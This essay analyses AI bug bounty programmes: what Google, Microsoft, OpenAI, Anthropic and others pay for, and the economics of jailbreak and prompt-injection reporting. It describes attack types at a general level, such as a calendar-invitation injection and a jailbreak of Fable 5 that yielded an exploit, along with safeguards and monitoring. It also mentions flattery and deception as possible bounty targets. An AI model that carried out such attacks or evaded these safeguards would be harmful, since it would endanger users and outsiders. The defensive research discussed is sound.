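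Google began paying for flaws in its AI products in 2023, through a bounty for abuse of its services, and started a separate programme for them in October 2025. The reward depends on what an attacker could do and which product is at risk. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, the highest reward before bonuses is $20,000, for attacks that change a victim's account or data through a flagship product, such as Search or the Gemini app. The same attack on a less prominent product, such as AI Studio, earns up to $15,000. Theft of sensitive data earns up to $15,000 for both kinds of product. Bonuses can bring a single reward to $30,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*.

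Google pays for much of what an attacker can achieve with a prompt injection, so SecurityWeek was slightly misleading when it listed prompt injections among the exclusions, along with jailbreaks and "alignment issues". The June 2026 critique gives the example of a calendar invitation that makes the recipient's AI do something she did not intend. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, which the new programme replaced for AI products, already covered an injection that the victim could not see and that changed her account, but not a jailbreak that produced offensive or false content in the hunter's own session. Google therefore pays for damage to someone else, whatever the technique, and does not pay for a prompt injection that damages nobody.

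Google says it leaves out harmful content because a vulnerability reward programme is not "the right format" for it. It asks people to use the reporting buttons in its products instead, partly because those reports record which model produced the output and in what context. That is a reasonable way to collect ordinary complaints, but it gives a skilled bug hunter no reason to spend a week looking for more serious problems.

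Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* shows that the company will pay well for AI flaws within its scope. In April 2025, it held an invitation-only AI hacking event in Tokyo, where bug hunters filed more than 70 reports and earned over $400,000, or roughly $5,700 per report. The open programme seems to have paid out more slowly. SecurityWeek reported that by October 2025, Google had paid a little over $430,000 for flaws in AI products since 2023. If that figure includes the Tokyo rewards, they make up nearly all of it.

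TechRadar's *Google paid over $17 million to bug hunters in 2025* reports that Google paid $350,000 through its new AI programme and $890,000 in AI-related payments overall. It is unclear how many years the larger figure covers. Even if Google paid all of it in 2025, it would be only about 5% of its bounty spending that year.

Microsoft's bounty scheme for Copilot, its AI assistant, covers both conventional software flaws and those specific to machine learning. It pays up to $30,000 for critical flaws and has added rewards of up to $5,000 for moderate ones, SecurityWeek reported. Eligible flaws include code injection and "inference manipulation", in which an attacker alters a model's responses without changing the model itself. Microsoft pays up to $8,000 for inference manipulation, the same maximum as for improper input validation, a standard programming fault. Flaws specific to machine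 learning can therefore earn as much as some conventional ones, provided the company sees them as security breaches.

Microsoft has extended its bounties to all its products, and ITPro's *The Microsoft bug bounty program just got a big update* reports that the company paid hunters more than $17 million in one year. ITPro does not give the share paid for AI flaws.

Meta has no separate AI scheme. In *Looking back at our bug bounty program in 2024* (2025), it announced that it would accept reports of privacy and security flaws in its language models, and mentioned "several impactful reports" on its generative AI tools. Meta gives the extraction of training data as an example, because a model may have memorised private information. Its general bounty pays at least $500 and has paid about $2 million in 2026 for flaws of every kind. Meta lists maximum rewards of $130,000 for taking over an account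 and $300,000 for running code remotely on someone's phone, but its summary of rewards doesn't list AI flaws.

Some companies that adapt AI for narrower purposes have followed. Adobe has added its Firefly image and video models to its bug bounty programme and published a list of the AI flaws it will not pay for.

### Amazon, xAI and the Chinese developers

Amazon lists AI flaws in its ordinary disclosure policy, according to Piao and colleagues. It is interested in reports of model theft and of inputs crafted to fool its models. It excludes hallucinations, in which a model presents something false as fact, on the grounds that they have "no clear application security impact".

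There is less evidence on xAI and the main Chinese developers. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with severe risks from technology, compared seven developers and found no bounties for universal jailbreaks at xAI, the maker of Grok, or at the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Zhipu. These companies may still have paid for conventional security flaws, which the comparison did not cover, and may have started other bounties since. The comparison also listed no paid scheme at OpenAI, which launched its first biology bounty that month.

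Huawei had a disclosure policy when Piao and colleagues looked, but the policy did not mention AI flaws.

### What 264 vendors accept

Piao and colleagues studied what AI companies in general tell bug hunters, beyond the few best-known developers. They compiled a sample of 264 companies from product lists in nine AI-related categories published by Gartner, a market research firm. For each company, they searched the main bounty platforms, the web and the standard file that holds a website's instructions for reporting security problems. They found 168 policies, some of which were only an email address. They coded every passage about AI and used archived copies to trace changes up to August 2025.

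Forty-six companies clarified their position on AI flaws, 115 were silent and 103 were classed as restrictive. A bug hunter can't tell from these labels whether she will be paid.

Of the 46 companies that clarified their position, only nine actively encouraged reports of AI flaws with detailed rules, among them Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic. Another 29, including Amazon, Apple and Nvidia, added AI products or flaws to an existing list with little explanation. The other eight, including OpenAI, sent AI reports to a separate, unpaid channel. OpenAI's classification is now out of date because of its 2026 safety programme.

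Companies whose policies did not mention AI flaws did not necessarily refuse reports of them. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, was one such company, but it had fixed a flaw that let an attacker run code through prompt injection. Another 49 of these companies used platforms whose reporting forms already had categories for AI flaws. A bug hunter could file a report with them but could not know in advance whether it was in scope.

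Of the 103 companies in the restrictive group, 96 had no channel for reporting flaws of any kind, and only seven explicitly refused AI reports. Tripadvisor was the earliest of the seven, in December 2018. Nubank, a Brazilian bank, described its exclusion as temporary.

The study is more informative about which kinds of flaw companies accept. The counts below show how many policies explicitly placed each kind in or out of scope.

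| Kind of flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Actions beyond a user's permissions | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying or stealing a model) | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning (corrupting what a model learns from) | 6 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucinations | 1 | 6 |

Companies accept flaws that expose customers' data or let outsiders take the model, and they usually turn down flaws whose only effect is text on the hunter's own screen. The numbers are small, so a few policy changes could move the middle rows, but the difference between the top and bottom rows is too large to dismiss.

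How a flaw is described also affects whether it qualifies. Piao and colleagues found that policies were more likely to accept a flaw when they described it by the security rule it broke than when they used a term such as "jailbreak". The categories overlap, since an attacker might use a jailbreak to reach someone else's data. A hunter with a borderline finding of this kind would do well to describe the stolen data first.

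Companies are inconsistent about paying for harmful output, partly because the category is broad, covering insecure code as well as offensive remarks. Some companies that exclude it also make exceptions. Priceline, a travel company, reviews AI reports case by case and pays if someone can exploit the flaw "in a meaningful way". Skyscanner, another travel company, gives hunters an example query for testing its AI for bias. These exceptions show that companies can pay for flaws in a model's output if they are willing to define them.

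Few companies publish their reward amounts. Piao and colleagues found 33 bounties with public reward information for AI flaws. Twenty used the same scale for AI and conventional flaws. Of the 13 with separate scales, nine paid more for AI flaws than for most conventional flaws of similar severity, and four paid less. None set its top AI reward above its top conventional one. There was little sign that companies generally paid less for AI flaws once they had accepted them. Most of the difference in how they treated the two kinds came from what they left out of scope.

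The flaws companies accept also differ from those that make the news. The researchers matched their vendors to 320 cases in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of these cases, but only about 5% of vendors accepted such problems as reportable flaws. This comparison probably exaggerates the gap, as the researchers acknowledge, because the database relies on press coverage and public submissions. A chatbot's embarrassing remark is more likely to appear in it than a data leak that engineers fixed quietly.

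### What OpenAI's safety bounty has paid

A published scope does not guarantee payment. Quinn reported in *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty* that Bugcrowd showed two rewards, averaging $500, a few days after OpenAI announced its Safety Bug Bounty in March 2026. The June critique reported six rewards and a recent average of $250. Because $250 is the lowest amount OpenAI offers, every reward in that average must have been $250. If both counts are right, four later rewards of $250 brought the total to about $2,000.

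OpenAI has rewarded far fewer safety flaws per month than security flaws. By late March 2026, its security bounty had rewarded 417 flaws in about three years, or roughly 12 a month. If the safety programme began in July 2025, as the critique says, it had rewarded about one flaw every two months. Counting from the programme's public launch on 25 March 2026, the rate was two or three a month.

Both dates could be right if OpenAI ran the programme privately before announcing it, and the averages give some support to this. The critique's $250 average covered the previous three months and would have been higher if it had included the two rewards averaging $500. OpenAI therefore probably paid those two before the public launch, although Quinn thought they came from the first few days. Such a fast start is possible, since hunters found 14 flaws within a day of the launch of OpenAI's security bounty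 in 2023, according to *OpenAI will pay you to join its 'bug bounty program'* (Pringle, 2023).

The critique offers three explanations for the low figures. OpenAI's systems may already be robust, too few people may be looking for flaws, or OpenAI may be judging reports strictly to save money. The critique describes the first as the most likely.

If OpenAI's systems were robust, hunters would find only minor faults, which would explain why the rewards are few and small. But Google is also a rich company with a large security staff, and its invited hunters filed more than 70 reports at one AI event in Tokyo. This suggests that skilled people can find plenty of flaws in large AI products when the pay is good. It doesn't show whose systems are safer, because Google has many more products than OpenAI and the Tokyo hunters were a select group.

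OpenAI's pay gives hunters a reason to look elsewhere. Someone who can hijack an agent can probably find security holes too, and may prefer a scheme that pays up to $100,000 to one that pays up to $7,500. The critique suggests advertising the safety programme inside the chatbot, which would raise awareness but not address the difference in pay. A shortage of hunters explains why there were few rewards, but not why the recent ones were all so small.

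Strict judging could explain both. According to the critique, OpenAI's 50% rule is too strict. The programme's rules do allow for "partial or probabilistic exploits" with a high impact, but the hunter has to prove that the result was not a fluke. OpenAI also sets the payout at its discretion.

Organisers may be strict because they receive a growing number of worthless reports, many of them written by AI, rather than to save money. In October 2026, Google stopped accepting reports about its products through its open-source bounty after a sharp rise in automated submissions, many of them invalid, according to Keverenge's *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* (2026). That bounty is for ordinary software, and AI flaws are harder to check. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* mentions the difficulty of deciding what counts as a valid bug when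 people attack a system in everyday language.

The critique does not consider a fourth possibility, that the most serious agent hijacks earn their rewards in the security bounty and so never appear among the six. OpenAI moves reports between the two programmes, and it also tells hunters to send flaws that give access to data or features beyond a user's permissions straight to the security bounty. If the most serious hijacks go there, the safety programme's record would leave out the flaws that looked most like security holes.

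A few more figures would make it easy to choose between these explanations, but OpenAI has not published them for the safety programme. The number of people testing would help distinguish robust systems from a shortage of hunters, many reports with few rewards would point to strict judging, and transfers between the programmes could simply be counted. Without these figures, the author's preference for robust systems is little more than a guess, and low pay combined with transfers seems at least as plausible.

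### Why repair cannot explain the prices

The large developers' public programmes pay for flaws that resemble security holes. OpenAI offers up to $100,000 for a conventional security hole and $7,500 for a way to hijack an agent, but its public programmes pay nothing for a jailbreak that only produces harmful text. Google, Microsoft and Meta make a similar distinction, although they set their rewards differently.

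OpenAI and Anthropic offer unusually large rewards for universal jailbreaks on biology, though their programmes for these flaws are not unusual in their openness. OpenAI offers $50,000, nearly seven times its maximum for hijacking an agent, and Anthropic offers $35,000, more than Google will pay for any AI flaw.

There is also a smaller market outside the developers' own programmes. 0DIN offers $500 to $15,000 for flaws in other companies' models, and its *Program Scope* has a separate category for jailbreaks. 0DIN lists several versions of Google's Gemini, so a hunter may be able to sell it a jailbreak that Google would not buy.

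These exceptions suggest that companies have reasons for excluding harmful output beyond being unable to fix it. OpenAI pays $50,000 for a universal jailbreak but excludes one that produces insults, although the first is no easier to repair, so the severity of the possible harm must be part of the reason. It cannot be the whole reason, because OpenAI's public schemes also exclude jailbreaks that yield detailed help with hacking, while its safety bounty pays for ways to evade an account ban.

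## What the organising company gains

The exclusions in OpenAI's public bounties make sense if the company is mainly paying to prevent harm to itself. In his 2023 study for Rethink Priorities, Levermore predicted that bounties for machine-learning systems were "unlikely to be profitable for the organizing company". He also noted that flaws in a model are harder to fix than ordinary bugs, and that much of the harm falls outside the company. A short calculation shows how each factor affects a company's decision.

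### How to calculate value capture

A report prevents a loss only if someone would otherwise have exploited the flaw and the company manages to fix it. Let p be the chance that someone exploits the flaw if it stays unfixed, and f the chance that a report leads to a working fix. Then:

- company's benefit = p × f × the company's own loss
- society's benefit = p × f × everyone's loss, including the company's
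- value capture = company's benefit ÷ society's benefit

A company acting for profit runs a bounty only if its own benefit exceeds the cost of rewards and triage.

In an invented example, a jailbreak has a 2% chance of being exploited, and a report has a 60% chance of leading to a fix. Exploitation would cost the developer $5m in lost business and legal claims, and would cost other people $95m. The report is worth 0.02 × 0.6 × $5m, or $60,000, to the company and $1.2m to society as a whole, so the company captures 5% of the value. If the developer stood to lose $50m instead, perhaps because a regulator would step in, the report would be worth $600,000 to the company out of a total of $1.74m, and the company would capture about 34%.

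A company can gain from running a bounty even when it captures little of the value. Suppose rewards and triage cost $45,000 per valid report. The company that gains $60,000 comes out $15,000 ahead and needs no donor, though it captures only 5% of the value. But if the flaw is harder to repair and f falls to 40%, the company gains only $40,000 and drops the scheme, although each report would still be worth $800,000 to society. Value capture is 5% in both cases because p and f cancel out of the ratio.

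The formula leaves out the cost of repairs and the chance that the company would have found the flaw anyway, in which case the report only saved it some time. *How to Make My Bug Bounty Cost-effective?* models an organisation that weighs the damage from attacks against the costs of paying bounties, responding to reports and patching. Patching a chatbot can also annoy customers when a new filter blocks their harmless requests.

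Anthropic (2025) conceded in its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* that nobody can yet make confident quantitative statements about the risk that AI will help someone cause a catastrophe with a weapon. A company that sets a reward for a biology jailbreak therefore relies on judgement, and probably on benefits other than preventing an attack.

### Fixes, evidence and silence

The most obvious benefit is being able to fix the flaws that are found. Anthropic says it can often deal with a jailbreak in one to ten days by adjusting its classifiers. An attack that exposes a more basic weakness may need a new kind of defence, which takes weeks or months. By May 2025, the company's bounty and its other red teaming had found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, and it had a remedy for each. This suggests that f can be fairly high for a classifier, which a company can retrain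 without changing the main model. But the evidence is the company's own assessment, and the public version of the report omits sensitive details.

A bounty also produces evidence that safeguards work. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling increasingly capable models, a model that might help novices build certain weapons must have safeguards that withstand "persistent attempts to misuse" it. In the 2025 report, Anthropic argued that it had met this standard, citing the bounty both as one of the safeguards and as a source of test results. For example, Anthropic estimated that the four people who passed all eight levels of the public challenge needed at least 33 hours each and 50 on average. Even after getting seven answers, each of them needed at least three hours of work to get the eighth.

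Failed attacks are also valuable to the company, which the formula leaves out. If 300 people try to break a safeguard and nearly all of them fail, the failed attempts give the company nothing to fix, but they support the case for releasing the model. For a flagship product, that support could easily be worth more than all the rewards.

The company also gets this testing cheaply. In 2025, Anthropic offered between $1,500 and $26,000 for a universal jailbreak, and calculated that the top reward would pay a skilled hunter $520 an hour for 50 hours of work. Only a successful hunter earns that rate, and the average for all participants in its earlier schemes was far lower.

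The drawback is that the company has an interest in the result. Anthropic chose the questions, set the pass mark and interpreted its own standard, which it acknowledged others might read more strictly. It also warned that the classifiers it was about to deploy might be easier to beat than the ones tested, because they were smaller and meant to block fewer harmless requests.

Anthropic also seeks two smaller benefits from its bounty. It runs its monitoring system on the bounty's traffic to test whether the system detects people who get past the defences, which is hard to measure among ordinary users because nobody knows which of them are attackers. It also wants the bounty to be a central channel for reports of jailbreaks already circulating in public.

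A bounty can also help a company recruit, since the company can see what a hunter can do before offering her a job. Levermore thought that a bounty might be worth running for this reason even if it added little to a developer's existing tests. Rivals and independent auditors may benefit too, by hiring hunters who made their names in the company's scheme.

A bounty programme could help or harm the company's reputation. An open invitation to attack a product suggests confidence in it, and Levermore expected well-run schemes to earn trust from customers and governments. He also thought bounties for harmful AI behaviour would attract worse press than ordinary security bounties. A chatbot explaining how to make a bomb is an easy subject for a headline, even when the developer paid for the discovery.

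A company can limit this risk by controlling what hunters publish. Anthropic's rules forbid hunters from revealing even fixed jailbreaks, which gives it much more control than it has over a stranger who posts one on social media. Some of that secrecy protects everyone, but it also spares the company embarrassment, which benefits the company financially without benefiting the public.

Levermore worried that bounties would silence useful warnings. In 2023, users published alarming conversations with "Sydney", the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine. One person he consulted argued that publishing them did very little harm and got policymakers interested in AI risk. If Microsoft had bought those conversations through a bounty and kept them private, that would have been good for the company and perhaps bad for everyone else. But Levermore also expected an open contest to lead to more disclosure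 than an audit or a hired red team, whose members have contracts and personal ties with the company.

### The Fable 5 shutdown

In June 2026, a jailbreak led to the withdrawal of Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for more than two weeks. Fable 5 was on general release, and Mythos 5 is built on the same underlying system.

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and hosts its models, found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case, the model also supplied an exploit, or code that takes advantage of a vulnerability. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the US Treasury Secretary about the jailbreak, according to Tech Times' *Amazon Triggered Claude Fable 5 Shutdown* (2026), which relied on Wall Street Journal reporting. The Commerce Secretary then issued a directive under export control rules.

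The directive reached Anthropic on the afternoon of 12 June. It barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. To make sure it complied, the company disabled both models for every customer, though its other models stayed available.

Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. It said that the demonstration it had seen uncovered only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. Government and private testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5's safeguards before its release without finding a universal jailbreak.

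The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring the models the next day. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reported that Fable 5 returned with a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic admitted that the classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding. The company opened a programme on HackerOne for reports of similar jailbreaks and worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for how serious a jailbreak is.

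None of these sources estimates Anthropic's loss, but even a low guess is large compared with a bounty. If the shutdown cost $1m a day in sales, the total over 18 days would be $18m. With the same 2% chance of exploitation and 60% chance of a fix, a report that might have prevented that loss would have been worth $216,000 to Anthropic, about six times its top reward for a universal jailbreak. The real loss could have been smaller if most customers switched to Anthropic's other models, or much larger if some lost confidence and left.

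The loss came from the government's reaction, and nobody reported any victims of the jailbreak itself. By shutting down the product, the government made Anthropic bear a loss from a risk that would otherwise have fallen mostly on other people. If developers expect this to happen again, they have more to gain from finding jailbreaks, as in the $50m version of the example. They also have more reason to want to learn of a jailbreak before the government does, which makes control over publication more valuable to them.

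A bounty probably would not have prevented the shutdown. The people who found the jailbreak worked for a large company whose chief executive could call a cabinet member, and they had little need for a $35,000 reward. Anthropic's ongoing bounty also covers only biological threats, so an independent hunter with the same technique could not have claimed a reward under it. The new HackerOne programme covers such jailbreaks, although Poireault mentions no rewards.

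### What ordinary software bounties cost and return

Most of the evidence from more than a decade of research suggests that software bounties are a bargain for the company. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) examined three years of bounties for flaws in Chrome and Firefox. Google spent about $580,000 on 501 rewards, or about $1,160 each, and Mozilla spent about $570,000 on 190 rewards, or $3,000 each. The reports accounted for 28% of the vulnerabilities that Google patched and announced in that period, and 24% of Mozilla's.

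According to SecurityWeek, the study found both schemes anywhere from two to hundreds of times more cost-effective than hiring security researchers. As with Anthropic's schemes, this is because the company pays only for success. Most people who earned anything from either browser's bounty earned a single reward, and hunting for flaws did not typically pay as much as a full-time job.

Studies that count only rewards understate the cost of bounties. *Hacking for good* (Sridhar and Ng, 2021) describes an analysis of public schemes on HackerOne and Bugcrowd that put the average cost at $85,000 a year for 156 vulnerabilities, or about $545 each. That figure excluded the platforms' subscription fees, the cost of managing the scheme and the time staff spent sifting reports.

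Sridhar and Ng's own study measures how hunters respond to the size of rewards, using HackerOne's records of more than 50,000 valid reports from August 2014 to January 2020. They estimated an elasticity of between 0.1 and 0.2, which means that a 10% rise in rewards brought in only 1% to 2% more valid reports. They say the true elasticity is probably higher, because they had no data on how severe each flaw was. They concluded that hunters care a great deal about things other than money, such as experience and reputation, and that even a company with a small budget can benefit from a bounty. Ng worked for HackerOne, which has a commercial interest in persuading small companies of this.

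A low elasticity makes additional reports expensive. Suppose a company receives ten valid reports a month and pays $1,000 for each. It doubles the reward and, with an elasticity of 0.2, receives twelve. Its monthly bill rises from $10,000 to $24,000, so each of the two additional reports costs $7,000. A company that gains $5,000 from a report would keep the old reward, even if the additional reports were worth far more to the public.

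The best hunters seem to respond more strongly to higher rewards. When Google raised its rewards in 2024, Wang and colleagues found an elasticity of about 0.2 for all flaws, in line with HackerOne's data, but about 7 for flaws in Google's most sensitive systems. Reports of these flaws rose from one every three months to more than three a month, while the average payment rose from about $7,400 to $16,600. Each additional such flaw therefore cost Google about $17,600 in rewards. The elasticity of 7 rests on roughly 6 flaws before the change and 20 after it, so the true value could be anywhere from 2 to 32, though even 2 is more than ten times the estimate from HackerOne's data.

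If jailbreak hunters behave the same way, a developer can get many examples of common problems by paying very little, but should pay a lot if it wants a rare universal jailbreak. Anthropic and OpenAI have moved in this direction by raising their top rewards and cutting the smaller ones.

Sridhar and Ng also found that older schemes received fewer valid reports, presumably because hunters had already found the easy flaws. The oldest quarter of schemes received at least 2.6 fewer a month than the newest quarter, a large gap when the typical scheme received only four. An AI bounty could stay productive for longer, because AI developers replace their models every few months and each new model may have new flaws.

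### When a bounty pays in theory

*Crowdsourcing from Hackers* (Zhou and Hui, 2026) presents a mathematical model of a company's decision to offer a bounty. In the model, the company and a crowd of hackers race to find a single vulnerability. A hacker who finds it first can either misuse it, which costs the company a fixed sum, or report it for the reward. She reports it if the reward is at least as much as she would gain from misuse. A bounty therefore helps the company by attracting people who would not otherwise have looked and by persuading some potential attackers to report the vulnerability instead of misusing it.

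A bounty can also be worthwhile because it wins over would-be attackers, even if the company's own staff are better than outsiders at finding flaws. Suppose an attack would cost the company $5m, and a reward of $200,000 would attract 100 hackers, ten of whom would otherwise have attacked for a gain of $200,000. Zhou and Hui's test multiplies the company's loss by the attackers' share of the group, then compares the result with the reward needed to win them over. A tenth of $5m is $500,000, which is more than $200,000, so the bounty is worthwhile. If 900 people who would never have attacked also join, the attackers' share falls to 1% and the result to $50,000. The bounty may then lose money, because the company will probably pay the $200,000 to someone who was no threat.

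This suggests that buying off attackers works poorly for weapons jailbreaks. Someone who wants to build a weapon is unlikely to give that up for $35,000, and most people who jailbreak chatbots for fun would never have hurt anyone. A bounty can mainly win over people who would otherwise have published the method, and it is hard to say how many there are.

Zhou and Hui also found that, in their model, the company never offers more than the socially best reward and may offer less, even though it bears the whole loss from an attack. It can underpay because it ignores both what hunters gain from the reward and the effort that attackers no longer waste. The shortfall should be larger when a flaw also endangers outsiders, as a jailbreak on biology does.

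Governments can raise the rewards a company offers by penalising breaches or subsidising bounties. In the model, a penalty works better than a subsidy when the company is good at finding its own flaws, and worse when it is not. The wrong choice can distort the company's own search for flaws and leave society worse off. The Fable 5 directive worked a little like a breach penalty, but it was unpredictable, and a company cannot easily adjust its rewards to a penalty it did not expect.

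### Why "$50 per participant" misleads

Levermore writes in his summary that traditional bug bounties attract "roughly one participant per $50 of prize money", which makes bounties look even cheaper. He got this figure by dividing the rewards paid through HackerOne each year by the number of registered accounts. In 2021, for example, companies paid about $57m and HackerOne had a million accounts, or $57 per account.

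The number of registered accounts is a poor measure of participation, because fewer than 1% of HackerOne's accounts had ever earned a reward. At most 10,000 people therefore shared the $57m, an average of at least $5,700 each. Google paid more per person. Zhou and Hui report that it paid $17m to more than 700 people in 2025, or about $24,000 each.

The calculation also divides one year's payments by all the accounts opened since HackerOne began. The result fell from $142 in 2018 to $57 in 2021 because the number of accounts grew sixfold while payments little more than doubled. That could have happened without bounties becoming any better at attracting talent. Dividing the 2021 payments by the 400,000 accounts opened that year gives about $142 per newcomer, and most newcomers would never find a flaw.

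A developer that budgets $50 per participant for an AI bounty will be disappointed. A budget of $50,000 might attract 1,000 sign-ups, but the developer needs the few people who can beat a classifier, and one of them could earn the full $50,000 in OpenAI's biology bounty.

### Triage and AI-written reports

Every report takes staff time, including those that earn no bounty. Sridhar and Ng note that public programmes on HackerOne attract about 3.5 times as many hackers as private ones but receive about ten times as many invalid reports, or nearly three times as many per hacker. This helps to explain why 79% of the platform's programmes were private when HackerOne last published the figure.

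Duplicates also take up time, because staff have to check a report to discover that it is a duplicate. They have some value, since attackers will probably also find a jailbreak that 20 people found independently. Levermore thought developers would learn more from how often hunters submitted each type of flaw than from any single report. Zhou and Hui found that policies that are better at reducing duplicates can leave the company worse off.

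AI has made the flood of reports worse. Writing a plausible report used to take some knowledge and at least an hour or two, which put off people with nothing to report. A chatbot can now produce one in seconds, and staff still have to check whether the flaw exists.

How many reports a company can afford to check depends on how much it gains from a valid one. Suppose each report costs $150 to check. A company that gains $60,000 from a valid report and pays a reward of $35,000 has $25,000 left for triage, so it can afford to check 166 reports to find a valid one. A company that gains $1,000 and pays $250 can afford to check only five. Low-value bounties should therefore be the first to close, probably including those for minor harms from a chatbot.

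Google narrowed its open-source bounty in October 2026, which shows how an organiser may react to a large number of reports. However, one case is not enough to confirm a pattern, and this one involved ordinary software rather than machine-learning systems.

Organisers can also pay less for weak reports. OpenAI's new bonuses favour reports with a reliable demonstration, which Pogorelec says helps engineers isolate the flaw and see when an attacker could exploit it. Under its 2019 rules, Apple paid at most half the maximum reward for a basic demonstration without a working exploit.

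Bounties for universal jailbreaks are harder than most to flood with chatbot-written reports, because their organisers mostly admit selected hunters and set a fixed list of questions, and a second model can do much of the grading. A bounty for any plausible harm by an AI agent is much more exposed, because someone has to read each report and decide whether the harm could happen.

### When machines look for flaws

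AI can find real flaws as well as invent false ones, which changes the value of a human report. If a company's own tools would have found 80% of the flaws hunters report in time to prevent their exploitation, the $60,000 report from the earlier example is worth only $12,000 on average. But attackers can use similar tools. If that doubles the chance of exploitation to 4%, the value rises to $24,000. The company in this example would still cut its rewards, but it would raise them if its own tools were weak enough or attackers' tools strong enough.

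OpenAI raised its bug bounties in November 2026, even though its engineers already use the company's models to find and reproduce vulnerabilities and to test fixes, in a project called Defense Factory. The company evidently still expects people to find vulnerabilities that its models miss, or is worried about what attackers will find. It also set aside bonus money for short campaigns on new features, which hunters have had little time to examine.

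This evidence is about conventional security, and OpenAI did not raise its rewards for biology jailbreaks at the same time. But automation works on jailbreaks too. The experts who beat one of Anthropic's systems after bounty hunters had failed relied partly on automated tools.

An organiser could pay for bug-finding tools. HackerOne's *The Wolves of Vuln Street* describes research with economists and policy researchers from MIT and Harvard on the market for vulnerabilities that software makers do not yet know about. HackerOne had little reason to play down the value of bounties, but the research found that rewarding tools and techniques for finding vulnerabilities was a more efficient way to shrink attackers' stockpiles. Bounties still sped up discovery, especially in less mature software.

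For a developer, a tool that finds jailbreaks has an advantage over a single report because staff can run it again on every new model. The tool would also be useful to rivals and attackers, so a company that paid for one would have a strong reason to keep it private.

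## What the organising company does not capture

A developer that keeps a jailbreak-finding tool private protects only its own models. Levermore bases his case for outside funding on this kind of lost benefit to others. In his study for Rethink Priorities, he called AI safety a public good, which economists define as something people can enjoy without paying for it and without leaving less for others. He concluded that bounties might by default need an organiser with no ties to any developer, and money from philanthropists or the state.

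His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Developers cannot patch many model flaws quickly.
2. The worst harms fall on people outside the company.
3. A finding about one model often helps people who build or regulate others.
4. A profit-seeking company will therefore pay for too little.

Levermore directly states the points about repair and outside harm. The point about other models is implicit in his talk of a public good and in the benefits he expects from bounties, such as examples that persuade policymakers and lessons that rival developers can use.

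Slow repair makes a report less valuable to everyone, so by itself it does not show that the company gets too small a share of the value. But it does shift that value towards outsiders. Even when the developer has no fix, customers can avoid risky uses, regulators can set limits and rivals can check their own models.

Even if all three premises are true, companies will not underpay for every flaw. In the earlier example, a report was worth $60,000 to the company and $1.2m to society. If a hunter will find that flaw for $30,000, the company buys the report and the public gets the full benefit for nothing. The company will offer too little only for flaws that cost between $60,000 and $1.2m to find. The most important jailbreaks may well be in that range. Hunters spent an estimated 1,736 hours on one of Anthropic's later systems without finding a universal jailbreak, which would cost more than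 $170,000 at $100 an hour.

### How quickly developers can repair a model

When a company patches an ordinary bug, the hunter sees the result and the company can measure what it got for its money. Levermore expected companies to leave repairs to AI systems until a later version of the model, which would weaken the hunter's incentive to take part and the company's incentive to pay.

Safety classifiers have made this less true, since a developer can update one without retraining the model behind it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes training a classifier against Amazon's technique in less than three weeks. When the classifier blocks a request, a less capable model answers instead, so after a false alarm the user still gets an answer, though a somewhat worse one. Anthropic also deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless. A minor jailbreak may then reach only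 these requests, which form a "safety margin", and not the dangerous material beyond them. The margin annoys customers, and Anthropic later narrowed it for biology, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*.

Google has defended excluding jailbreaks by saying that fixing them requires "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) reply that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Both look for jailbreaks and want developers to accept more reports, but Anthropic's experience supports their claim. Anthropic still says that software vulnerabilities are generally easier to find and patch than jailbreaks.

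A classifier helps only when it can recognise the forbidden material. It can block instructions for making a nerve agent but cannot do much about a model that rates some job applicants unfairly, because each rating may look reasonable on its own. Flattery and deception, two behaviours Levermore suggested as targets for bounties, raise the same problem. A developer also cannot add a filter to a copy of a model someone has already downloaded.

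When no filter works, the quickest remedy is to restrict access to the model. *Deployment Corrections* (2023) warns that developers have reasons to avoid this, including harm to their business. They may fail to build the systems needed to restrict access, or set too high a bar for using them. Some repairs may therefore be slow because the developer chose to protect its business.

### How much of the harm returns to the company

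Market forces, liability law and regulation are the main incentives for companies to make their products safe, according to *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). Each makes a company bear some of the harm its products do to others.

Market forces depend on customers knowing which products are safe. Few passengers can judge the software in an aeroplane, and according to the paper, customers are likely to have the same trouble with complex AI models. They could learn from accidents, but they and the public would be at risk in the meantime.

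One of Levermore's contacts thought developers already had enough reason to prevent misuse, and companies would run such bounties without help from philanthropists. Levermore replied that market forces would probably work about as well as they do against laboratory leaks and other catastrophic risks. He expected some investment, with more going towards preventing misuse than towards guarding against models that pursue unintended goals, but less overall than would be best for society. He described this as an intuition and recommended further research.

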